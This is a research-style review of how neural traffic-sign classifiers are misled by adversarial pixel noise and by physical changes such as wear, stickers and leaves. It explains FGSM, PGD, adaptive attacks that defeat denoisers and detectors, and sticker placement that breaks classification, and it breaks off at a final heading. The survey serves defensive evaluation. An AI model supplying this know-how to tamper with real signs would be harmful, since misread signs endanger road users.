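# Explainable classifiers and manipulated traffic signs: physical modifications compared with adversarial noise

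## How sign classifiers work and what counts as a manipulated input

Traffic-sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from camera images. Cars use it to show the driver the current speed limit or to control their speed. Nearly all current systems use neural networks, programs that learn numerical weights from labelled examples. An input can mislead such a network because somebody has added computed noise to the digital image, or because the sign itself is dirty, faded, painted over or covered with stickers. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020) argued in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* that changes to the real sign are difficult to notice because the network tends to give the most likely answer anyway. They proposed a classifier that also lists the properties it has recognised, so that a missing property reveals the damage.

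### From camera to class

A recognition system detects signs in the frames of a forward-facing camera, marks each with a rectangle, and then classifies them. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, suppose that detectors rely mainly on a sign's shape and overall look and hardly on its pictogram, though they did not test this. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that lidar and similar instruments cannot read a sign, so no second sensor can correct a mistake in detection or classification.

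A German 80 km/h sign shows a black 80 on white inside a red ring. Once the detector has found the sign, software crops it out and scales it to a fixed size. The network design described in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) takes 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 numbers. The first layer slides 100 small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in every two-by-two block, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling complete this stage, called feature extraction, and leave 250 maps of three by three values. A layer of 300 units combines the features, and the last layer outputs 43 numbers, one for each class of sign.

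These 43 numbers are the logits, the raw scores of the classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 80 sign gets a logit of 9 for "80", 6 for "30" and 5 for "50", and that the other classes score so low that they hardly count. Softmax then gives about 94% to "80", 5% to "30" and 2% to "50", and the system chooses "80".

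This last step depends only on the differences between logits, so if a film of dirt lowered all 43 of them by 4, the probabilities would not change. Because the probabilities must sum to one, some class always receives the highest probability, even when none has much support, and the usual list of classes has no entry for an illegible sign. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that the image contained what the class requires. Kronenberger and Haselhoff add that the probabilities of neural networks often match their real accuracy poorly.

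In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models on sale in the United States and found that commercial systems commonly have a further stage, which keeps a detected sign and its location in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. Of the 30 combinations of sign, published attack and car they tested, 28 had no effect, and they consider this memory one likely major reason. Most research on manipulated signs omits this stage and measures success on single images, so its success rates do not carry over directly to cars.

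### The German benchmark

Much of that research uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010, in frames of 1360 by 1024 pixels. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs, dropped signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes, and 12,630 of those images form the test set. They put all the images of each physical sign in the same part of the data, so a classifier cannot score well on the test set by remembering individual signs.

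Images in GTSRB are already cropped around the sign, so a classifier doesn't have to detect it first. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page specifies one sign per image, with a border of about 10% around it, and sizes from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. The smallest images show distant signs whose digits are barely legible, and many of the largest have motion blur. Some signs have reflections or graffiti, so the benchmark contains a little ordinary physical modification, though nobody selected the images for it.

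About a third of the images show speed limits. *Defuse* (2021) lists eight speed-limit classes (20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h), which share the same ring and background and differ only in the digits. Most of the classifiers in the 2011 competition erred mainly by confusing one speed limit with another. A committee of networks of the design described above classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant and 98.84% for the average one. The committee's mistakes included a few signs with graffiti or reflections that people read easily.

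### Where a manipulation enters

Adversarial noise is a small change to many of an image's pixel values, computed from the classifier's gradients to make it err. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how much the network's error would grow if that value rose slightly. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, define the task as finding the smallest change ε for which f(x + ε) is a wrong output, where x is the image and f is the classifier. The size of ε can be measured, for instance, as the largest change to any single value. The noise is added after the camera has taken the picture, so the physical sign is unchanged. In experiments on GTSRB, it is added directly to the array of numbers that the network receives. An attacker who has no access to the network can compute the noise on a substitute and hope that it also fools the original.

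A physical modification is any accidental or deliberate change to the real sign before the camera photographs it, such as dirt, fading, graffiti or stickers. The change passes through every step, from the light on the sign and the lens to detection, cropping and scaling, and it can mislead the detector as well as the classifier. It also appears in every frame that a passing car records of the sign, at changing sizes and angles, whereas an attacker normally computes adversarial noise for one image.

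Some physical modifications are crafted attacks, in which someone optimises the shape, colour or position of the change to make a classifier err. Eykholt and colleagues (2017) describe the best-known example in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers for a real stop sign. They used photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, so that the pattern would still work on camera. The target classifier gave the intended wrong class in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

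Such stickers are physically on the sign, like mud, but unlike mud they are arranged to raise the logit of another class, as adversarial noise is. Kronenberger and Haselhoff give contamination and graffiti as their examples of changes to the real object, so Eykholt's results alone cannot show whether Kronenberger and Haselhoff were right about ordinary damage.

A few published attacks fit neither definition neatly. Pavlitska and colleagues list a translucent sticker on the camera lens, which is physical but does not alter the sign. Many experiments simulate stickers digitally. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) places a computed square over 2.4% of a GTSRB image, and the pixels in the square can take any value. The square represents a sticker, but it does not have to work after being printed, from different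 distances or in different weather.

### A wrong class, or a right class with part of its grounds gone

Either kind of manipulation can make the classifier predict the wrong class, or it can remove part of the evidence for the right class without changing the prediction. For example, a classifier may still output "80" for an 80 km/h sign whose 8 has worn off. Discussions of the subject often conflate these two outcomes, and accuracy, the usual measure, reflects only the first.

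A monitor that watches the classifier during operation can therefore be designed to detect errors or to detect alterations. The table gives the ideal response of each type of detector to four invented cases of an 80 km/h sign.

| State of the sign and image | Predicted class | Detector of errors | Detector of alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign intact, adversarial noise in the image | 30 | reject | reject |
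| The 8 has worn away | 80 | accept | reject |
| Mud on the rim, digits clear | 80 | accept | reject |
| Sign intact, but distant and blurred | 30 | reject | accept |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes detecting a model's errors from detecting unusual inputs. An ideal error detector accepts every input the model classifies correctly, a set the paper calls the model's scope, and rejects all others. A detector of unusual inputs instead checks whether an image resembles the training data. In one of the paper's examples, brightening photographs of animals and vehicles lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unusual would have rejected about four correct answers for every wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario,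 Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes inputs that could cause a failure from those that do, since a model may still classify a difficult image correctly.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that only errors should count when researchers evaluate a monitor. This criterion leaves out cases like the worn sign. When an 80 has lost its 8, the classifier cannot distinguish it from a 30 or a 50 in the same state, so a correct answer depends largely on luck. Saxena and colleagues measured a similar effect by blacking out one 9×9-pixel square in 32×32-pixel GTSRB images. An ordinarily trained network had an error rate of about 3% when the square was at the border of the image, but between 50% and 59% when it was in one of the four positions over the centre. An error detector is not meant to flag the remaining correct answers, including those for speed limits whose digits were hidden.

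A monitor that instead checks whether the features that justify the prediction are present would catch them. It would reject the sign without its 8 and accept the one with mud on its rim. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose such a check for a network that locates runways. The system discards a prediction when the network has found too few task-relevant features, even if the image lies within normal operating conditions and several models agree on the result.

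Pixel noise, like physical damage, can leave a classification without its grounds. Dankworth and colleagues describe a pixel-noise attack after which a network still outputs "stop sign" but no longer detects the octagon. The kind of manipulation and the kind of outcome therefore vary independently.

### Explainable classifiers and the claim of 2020

An explainable classifier outputs both a class and readable reasons for it, so that a person can check the prediction. For road signs, the natural choice is to give attributes as the reasons, such as shape, colour, digits or a symbol. *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) describes a 60 km/h sign as round, red, not crossed out and bearing the number 60. Developers can train a network to output attributes from the start, or take a finished network and fit a small additional model that predicts each attribute from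 the values in one of the network's inner layers.

Heat maps are the main alternative. A heat map marks the image regions that most influenced the predicted class, and software computes it after the prediction. For *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of synthetic German sign images, researchers measured what share of the marked influence fell on the sign and what share on its surroundings. A low share on the sign would suggest that the network relies on the background. But even if an 80 sign were missing its 8, all the marked influence could still fall on the sign, because a heat map shows where the influence came from, not whether an expected part is missing. An attribute report can be compared with a list of the attributes the sign should have.

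Kronenberger and Haselhoff based their argument on that comparison. They accept that developers can already prevent some adversarial attacks by denoising the input. They say changes to the real object are difficult to recognise because "the network compensates such errors and still predicts the most likely class", and that their own method can detect and reject these unclear inputs when necessary attributes are missing. These three claims appear in their review of earlier work, and they offer no experiment that compares the two kinds of manipulation. Each claim can be tested separately.

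- **Denoising can remove some adversarial noise.** The wording is cautious, and one working defence against one attack would satisfy it. How much it is worth depends on whether the defence still holds once the attacker knows about it.

- **Physical modifications are hard to recognise because of compensation.** This joins an observation to a cause. A test has to alter signs physically and count how often the class survives, and then establish whether a monitor that has only the class and its probability misses the alteration. Eykholt's stop sign already rules out the reading that networks compensate for every change to a sign.

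- **Missing attributes reveal the modification.** Kronenberger and Haselhoff illustrate this with an 80 km/h sign. The classifier predicts "80", but the attribute report contains only the round shape, red and white, and a 0, so the system rejects the prediction. For the method to work in general, the network must not report an 8 that is no longer there, even though it still predicts the class to which the 8 belongs, and it must reliably report the 8 on signs that are intact.

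## How adversarial noise changes the predicted class, and how far it can be removed

An attacker can make a network misread an 80 km/h sign by changing each pixel only slightly, as long as the changes all push the network's scores in the same direction. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and two standard methods use it to compute the noise.

### One step and many steps

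The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. In the notation of Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, the altered image is

x* = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y is its class, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on class y. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get one gradient value for every pixel value. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient value, and every pixel value moves by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, a pixel value of 0.50 with a negative gradient becomes 0.49. To get a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the sign term instead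 of adding it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x J(x_t, y))).

The step size is α. The projection Π returns any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value and keeps all values between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.03, α is 0.01, and a pixel value starts at 0.50 with a positive gradient. After three steps it is 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient has turned negative by then, the value drops to 0.52 instead. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step because it is accurate only close to the current image. Liao and colleagues note that repeated steps usually cause more errors than a single one.

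### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows where the effect comes from. Suppose a classifier computes the logit of "30" as a weighted sum of its inputs, the 6,912 values of a 48 by 48 pixel colour image. Let the weights have an average size of 0.05, ignoring their signs, and let the attacker change each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. Every one of the 6,912 contributions is then positive, and the logit rises by

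0.01 × 6,912 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5.

In the invented example of the 80 sign, the logits before the noise is added are 9 for "80", 6 for "30" and 5 for "50". The noise raises the logit for "30" to about 9.5. If the other logits stay the same, softmax then gives "30" about 61% and "80" about 39%. Each input changes by two or three of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is too little for a person to see.

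Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because positive and negative contributions cancel. If all weights had a size of exactly 0.05, noise with random signs would typically shift the logit by 0.01 × 0.05 × √6,912, or about 0.04. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy pictures from a poor camera and still fail on adversarial noise that is no stronger. The aligned effect grows with the number of inputs, the random one only with its square root, so larger images give the attacker a larger advantage if the weights stay the same size. (A sticker draws on the same sum, with large changes to a few inputs.)

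Real networks are not linear, but they have many layers, and each can magnify the changes it receives from the previous one. Liao and colleagues measured this on 30 photographs. For each layer, they took the difference between the outputs for the altered and original images and divided it by the size of the original output. The relative difference caused by adversarial noise grew through the network, and at the top it was much greater than that caused by random noise.

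### Noise on German signs

Dankworth and colleagues ran PGD against five network designs on GTSRB. The designs range from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, to a vision transformer (ViT), which relates patches of the image to one another. They then retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The table gives the networks' F1 scores, averaged over five runs. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network recognises with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

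| Network | Clean images, before | PGD images, before | Clean images, after retraining | PGD images, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.057 | 0.973 | 0.906 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.114 | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.003 | 0.907 | 0.667 |
| ViT | 0.917 | 0.000 | 0.932 | 0.866 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.943 |

Before retraining, no network scored above 0.12 on the attacked images. After retraining, LeNet-5 reached 0.906, within 0.07 of its score on clean signs, while ResNet-8 was still 0.24 below its clean-sign score.

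Scores on clean images also rose. Liao and colleagues report that adversarial training sometimes has this effect on small datasets, though not on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the gain probably comes from the additional training itself, because Dankworth and colleagues compare the retrained networks with networks that had no further training. VGG-16 improved from 0.880 to 0.992 when they retrained it on noise computed for quite different goals.

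The noise in this experiment was probably visible. Dankworth and colleagues set ε to 0.3 after trying several values on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and kept that value for the signs. They do not state the scale of the pixel values. If it runs from 0 to 1, as software for such attacks normally assumes, 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness levels. The noise could then brighten a black digit to 0.3 and darken the white around it to 0.7, cutting the contrast from 1.0 to 0.4. MNIST digits remain legible after this because they are nearly pure black and white. In a dark photograph of a road sign, the digit and its background may already differ by less than 0.3. The pixel values may instead have been scaled to a standard deviation of one. If that deviation were a quarter of the full brightness range, 0.3 would still be about 19 levels, more than the 16 in Liao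 and colleagues' strongest noise. The results are therefore evidence about heavy noise. Fainter noise would presumably do less damage to the retrained networks, but the experiment did not measure how much less.

Other details may make the retrained networks look better than they are. Dankworth and colleagues do not state whether they computed new noise against each retrained network or reused noise made for the original. Reused noise tests only whether a network withstands an old attack, and an attacker with access to the new weights would compute new noise from them. The PGD attack may also have been too weak, perhaps because its steps were too small or too few. On MNIST it left the vision transformer with an F1 score of 0.430, whereas single-step FGSM brought the same design down to 0.213. Well-chosen repeated steps should do at least as much harm as one step with the same budget.

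Dankworth and colleagues fitted small additional models to the original networks to identify shape, colour and symbol, and did not update these models when they retrained the networks. After PGD retraining, the average F1 score for symbols, which include the numbers on speed-limit signs, fell in four of the five network designs, including a drop from 0.653 to 0.009 in VGG-16. A developer who hardens an explainable classifier against noise in this way has to refit the additional models afterwards.

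### Cleaning the image first

A denoiser tries to repair the classifier's input and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Kronenberger and Haselhoff remark that denoising can already prevent certain attacks, citing Liao and colleagues. Liao and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, not road signs, and defended an already trained classifier, Inception v3.

They first trained a denoiser to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel. It estimates the noise in the attacked image and subtracts it. Training minimises ||x − x̂||, the sum of the absolute differences between the clean image x and the repaired image x̂. For noise of 16 brightness levels, computed with access to the classifier, the denoiser reduced the average difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164. But the classifier's accuracy on these images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%, because its layers amplified the remaining noise until it was again large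 enough to change the class.

The high-level representation guided denoiser corrects for this by changing what the denoiser has to match. Its training minimises

||f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)||,

where f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier. In the version that Liao and colleagues preferred, this layer is the logits. At each training step, the denoiser repairs an attacked image, the classifier computes logits for the repaired image and for the clean original, and the training procedure adjusts the denoiser to bring the two sets of logits closer together. The classifier's own weights stay fixed, and the procedure needs no class labels. The training set consisted of 210,000 attacked images, which Liao and colleagues made from 30,000 photographs with FGSM and its repeated form.

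The next table shows the classifier's accuracy with each defence. In the columns marked "own", the attacker computed the noise with access to the classifier; in those marked "other", the noise came from a different network. The numbers 4 and 16 are the largest change to any pixel value, in brightness levels.

| Defence | Clean | Own, 4 | Own, 16 | Other, 4 | Other, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
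| Pixel-by-pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The denoiser trained on logits restored almost all of the lost accuracy at 4 levels and most of it at 16, while lowering accuracy on clean images by half a percentage point. It also raised the accuracy of a ResNet it had not trained with from 38.4% to 71.7% at 16 levels. A closely related version came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, scoring 0.953 against the runner-up's 0.924. The organisers tested the entries against 156 attacks. The winning entry combined four classifiers, two of which had already undergone adversarial training, so its score was not due to the denoisers alone.

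Liao and colleagues found that images repaired by their denoiser contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so the name "denoiser" is slightly misleading. The method removes part of the attacker's pattern and adds a pattern of its own, which pushes the classifier's outputs back towards their original values. They call it an anti-adversarial transformation for this reason.

The table also shows that noise is less effective when the attacker has no access to the classifier. At 16 levels, noise made with another network reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 41.0%, compared with 14.4% for noise made with the classifier itself. The drop to 41.0% is still large, and an attacker can build a better substitute by observing the target's outputs. Pavlitska and colleagues describe such an attack on GTSRB by Papernot and colleagues, who sent images to a network, trained a substitute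 on its predictions, and found that noise made for the substitute also misled the original.

### When the attacker knows about the denoiser

All the noise in that table was computed without taking the denoiser into account. The attacker in these tests knows the classifier's weights but computes the gradient as if there were no denoiser in front of it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their white-box attacks, those with full access to the classifier, should really be called oblivious.

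An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) describes one that used Liao and colleagues' own code and trained models. The denoiser D and the classifier f together form a longer network, f(D(x)). The denoiser involves no randomness, and an attacker can compute gradients through it as through any other layers, so Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD on the whole network. With changes of at most 4 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 75.2% that Liao and colleagues had measured under oblivious noise of the same size. Attacks aimed at a specific wrong class produced that class every time.

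The same paper examines pixel deflection, a defence that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The replacement step has no usable gradient, which blocks plain PGD. Athalye and Carlini approximated this step when computing the gradient and again reduced accuracy to 0%. They obtained the wrong class they had chosen for 97% of images. Because the defence is random, they counted a success only if that class appeared in nine runs out of ten.

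Kronenberger and Haselhoff's sentence is still literally true, since denoising does prevent certain attacks, namely those by people who don't know about it or don't adapt to it. But it is a much weaker reason to regard noise as the manageable problem, and the paper that undermines it was already public when they wrote. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits the denoiser with better robustness against both white-box and black-box attacks.

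A car's denoiser may be vulnerable even if only the manufacturer has its weights. Athalye and Carlini argue that an attacker without the weights may still know what kind of defence is in use, and that in their experience defences that fail against attackers with full access tend to fail against those without it. They did not test this for Liao and colleagues' denoiser, so it remains uncertain how well that denoiser would work against an attacker who knows of it but must use a substitute model.

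Newer purification methods rebuild the image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. A common design first adds random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then removes all the noise in many small steps. As a result, the gradient takes a lot of computation and differs on every run. Pixel deflection was also random and still failed, but the failure of two methods from 2018 doesn't show how well later ones work. The useful measure for any of them is accuracy under an attack that computes the gradient through both the purifier and the classifier and averages it over repeated runs.

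### Detecting noise without removing it

A system that cannot repair an attacked image might still detect it and refuse to classify it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detectors, five gave no additional protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

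Their tests of two similar detectors show how such an attack proceeds. Grosse and colleagues had retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked images. Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network to sort clean images from attacked ones. Against attackers who didn't know about them, these detectors caught about 98% of attacked MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they caught 70% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 40%, which would make them impractical even against these attackers.

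To get past them, Carlini and Wagner searched for an image x′ that minimises

||x′ − x||² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original. In the second, Z_t is the logit of the class the attacker wants and the inner maximum is the highest logit of any other class, so ℓ falls until the wanted class leads by a margin κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. For the separate detector, Carlini and Wagner merged detector and classifier into one imaginary classifier with an additional class, "attacked", whose logit is

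(Z_D + 1) · max_j Z_j,

where Z_D is the detector's output. If Z_D is above zero, meaning the detector considers the image attacked, this logit is higher than every other; if Z_D is below zero, it is not. An image on which the wanted class wins in the merged classifier therefore misleads the real classifier and passes the detector too. The search succeeded for every MNIST digit against both defences. The attacker had to change the images only slightly more than before: the average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 2.26 for the extra class and to 2.31 for the separate detector. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

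An argument that Tramèr published in 2022 helps to explain why detecting adversarial noise is so hard. Suppose a classifier with a reject option accepts every clean image x and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies any altered version within distance ε of x. It can be used to build a second classifier that gives the right class, without rejecting, for all noise up to ε/2. Given an altered image x′, the second classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the first classifier accepts, and outputs the class of that image. The search always succeeds because x itself is within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x, so the first classifier's class for it is right.

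The argument implies that if a detector can catch all noise of a given size, correct classification under noise of half that size is possible in principle. Robust classification has proved very difficult, so claims of near-perfect detection deserve suspicion. However, the argument does not prove that good detectors are impossible, and the search would take far too long to be a usable defence. The argument covers any rule for rejecting inputs, including a check on recognised attributes if a developer offers it as a guarantee against noise.

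Testing without an adaptive attacker remains common. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) propose a detector for robots that label every pixel of a scene. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass many detectors, but report figures only for FGSM. At ε = 0.02, the average overlap between predicted and reference regions fell from 1.00 to 0.48. This measures the damage to labelling and doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

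### Whether noise is the easier problem

Adversarial noise has practical advantages for the defender. It has an exact definition, so a developer can generate any amount of it from clean images they already have and train on it, as Dankworth and colleagues and Liao and colleagues did. Unlike dirt on a sign, noise also requires access to the data between the camera and the network, which ordinary computer security can try to block.

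Dirt, however, does not change in response to a defence, so a system that handles 75% of a representative sample of dirty signs should handle about 75% of those it meets later. The denoiser also scored about 75% against noise of 4 brightness levels, but its score fell to zero when two researchers designed an attack against it. Noise is therefore the easier manipulation to handle only if the attacker ignores the defence. If the attacker knows the defence and has full access, noise is probably harder to handle than ordinary damage. The maker of a crafted sticker can adapt to a defence in the same way.

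## What dirt, graffiti and stickers do to sign classifiers

Changes to a real sign range from unintended weathering to patterns computed to mislead a network. Wear and dirt come from weather, traffic and age. Vandals usually spray graffiti or put stickers on signs without thinking about cameras. Someone acting more deliberately may put an ordinary sticker on the part that distinguishes the sign from similar ones, such as the 3 on a 30 km/h sign. In a crafted physical attack, the attacker uses a classifier's outputs or gradients to optimise the change. Even an everyday sticker counts as a crafted attack if a computer has searched for the most damaging place to put it.

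### Large changes to few pixels

The linear classifier used earlier to explain adversarial noise shows how much optimisation matters. It computes the logit of "30" from 6,912 inputs, with weights of average size 0.05. Suppose a sticker covers 5% of the inputs, about 346 of them, and changes each by 0.5, half the brightness range. If the changes have nothing to do with the weights, most of them cancel, and the logit typically moves by

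0.5 × 0.05 × √346 ≈ 0.5.

If every change follows the sign of its weight, the contributions add up to

0.5 × 0.05 × 346 ≈ 8.6.

In the invented example of the 80 km/h sign, the logits were 9 for "80", 6 for "30" and 5 for "50". The unrelated sticker might raise the logit of "30" to 6.5, which leaves "80" with a probability of about 91%. The optimised sticker raises it to 14.6, which gives "30" a probability of more than 99%. The logit of "30" has to rise by 3 to match that of "80". An optimised sticker can do this by covering 120 inputs, less than 2% of the image. An unrelated one would have to cover 14,400 inputs, more than twice as many as the image has.

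The calculation for the unrelated sticker makes the idealised assumption that the changes and the weights are independent. A sticker usually has large areas of one colour, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights, so the contributions cancel less than the square root implies. A sticker on top of a digit is related to the weights, because the weights there respond to the digit. The figure of 8.6 is an upper limit, because white pixels cannot become brighter and no printed sticker can follow the weight of every pixel.

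### Wear, dirt and ordinary vandalism

Real damage is fairly harmless on average. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on photographs of signs with real damage. A classifier without special training identified 90.1% of them correctly. They do not state which network this was. If it was the ResNet-18 from their other experiments, which classified 96.5% of intact signs correctly, the damage lowered its accuracy by about six percentage points.

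Training on damaged examples recovered most of this loss. Applying common image corruptions, such as blur and fog, to half of the training images raised accuracy on the damaged signs to 93.4%. Using simulated wear instead raised it to 95.4%. Both figures combine light and heavy damage, so they don't show how accurate the classifier is on signs that have lost a digit or symbol.

The most detailed study of ordinary stickers is *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), in which Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues trained 11 networks on GTSRB. The networks belong to five design families and have 16 to 152 layers. The study covers five classes of sign: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing.

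Bayzidi and colleagues pasted pictures of everyday stickers onto photographs of the signs. A pasted sticker often looks too bright or too sharp, and a network might react to this mismatch instead of to the covered area. They therefore scaled each sticker's brightness according to the photograph's average pixel value. To match the contrast, they multiplied the sticker's pixel values by σ(x)/σ(o), where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values, x is the photograph and o is the sticker. They also added horizontal motion blur, using more when the photograph itself was blurred.

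To imitate ordinary vandalism, Bayzidi and colleagues chose stickers and positions at random and repeated each experiment 100 times. Up to five stickers, covering about 20% of the sign, did not reduce accuracy significantly, even on the 30 km/h and children crossing signs, whose distinguishing features lie close together in the centre. The rest of the sign is usually enough for the network to identify it. However, averaging over 100 random placements hides the effect of the occasional sticker that lands on the 3 of the 30 km/h sign. The experiments also did not include fluorescent or other unusual materials, which can look very different on camera.

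Both studies support the observation with which Kronenberger and Haselhoff began, that a classifier often still predicts the right class for a damaged sign.

### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

The same everyday stickers did far more damage when Bayzidi and colleagues chose where to place them. One of their two methods, the saliency-guided method, starts from a heat map of the gradient of the class score for every pixel. Software places the first sticker on the peak of the map, deletes that area and a margin around it, and places the next sticker on the highest remaining peak.

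The Monte Carlo method searches by random trials and does not need gradients. It tries every sticker in the collection at 100 random positions and measures the network's average loss over all the images. It keeps the sticker and position that give the highest loss, then repeats the search to add another sticker.

Monte Carlo placement was the most damaging method for every class and network. Two or three stickers brought accuracy on the children crossing sign close to zero. The 30 km/h sign was the most sensitive of the five, because only its first digit separates it from signs such as 20 and 80. The stop sign was the most robust. It has an octagonal outline and a word, and no other GTSRB class resembles it, so the search found no single feature to cover.

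Positions that worked against one network often worked against the others. When Bayzidi and colleagues chose positions using ResNet-18, that network's accuracy fell to 8.6% and the average for the other ten fell to about 32%. Positions chosen using InceptionV3 were the least effective on other networks, but still reduced average accuracy across all 11 to 53.3%. The vulnerable place therefore depends largely on the sign, and a vandal could find it on a 30 km/h sign without a computer.

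They then put real stickers on real signs and filmed each sign in 4K with a phone on the dashboard of a car approaching from 50 metres. They could not test every combination, so they picked two networks by hand for each class, or three for children crossing. For comparison, they tried two crafted attacks. These were the adversarial patch, a printed pattern meant to cause errors wherever it appears, and robust physical perturbations (RP2), the method behind Eykholt's stop sign. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the video frames.

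| Stickers on the sign | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Adversarial patch | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| RP2 | 29.2 | 67.1 | 100 | 72.0 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary stickers, Monte Carlo placement | 0.7 | 2.6 | 100 | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The ordinary stickers did the most harm although they covered the least area, 18% of the sign compared with 20% for RP2 and 24% for the adversarial patch. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that covering important features matters more than adding a misleading pattern. After inspecting the RP2 stickers, they attribute even these results to the area the stickers covered. They did not test this explanation by putting plain stickers of the same shape in the same places. The exact percentages may not be typical, because the study used only two or three hand-picked networks per class.

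A sticker that completely hides the 3 removes the information the network needs, as wear did to the 80 km/h sign described earlier. More robust training cannot restore that information. Bayzidi and colleagues suggest much the same check as Kronenberger and Haselhoff, that if a system outputs 30 km/h, a 3 must be visible in the image.

Leaves can have the same effect as stickers. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs. For each combination of sign and leaf, they searched a grid of positions, eight rotations and several sizes, from 10% to 50% of the sign's area. They were able to change the predicted class for 10 of the 15 combinations. All three leaves worked on the merge, turn right and pedestrian crossing signs, one worked on the stop sign, and none worked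 on the yield sign. The network classified the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with about 97% confidence.

These results show that a harmful position exists for most of the combinations, but not how likely a falling leaf is to land there. The experiment was also small, with one photograph per sign, one network and no real leaves. The method's main advantage for an attacker would be deniability, because anyone who found the leaf would probably assume it had fallen from a nearby tree.

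### Crafted stickers and the dispute over detectors

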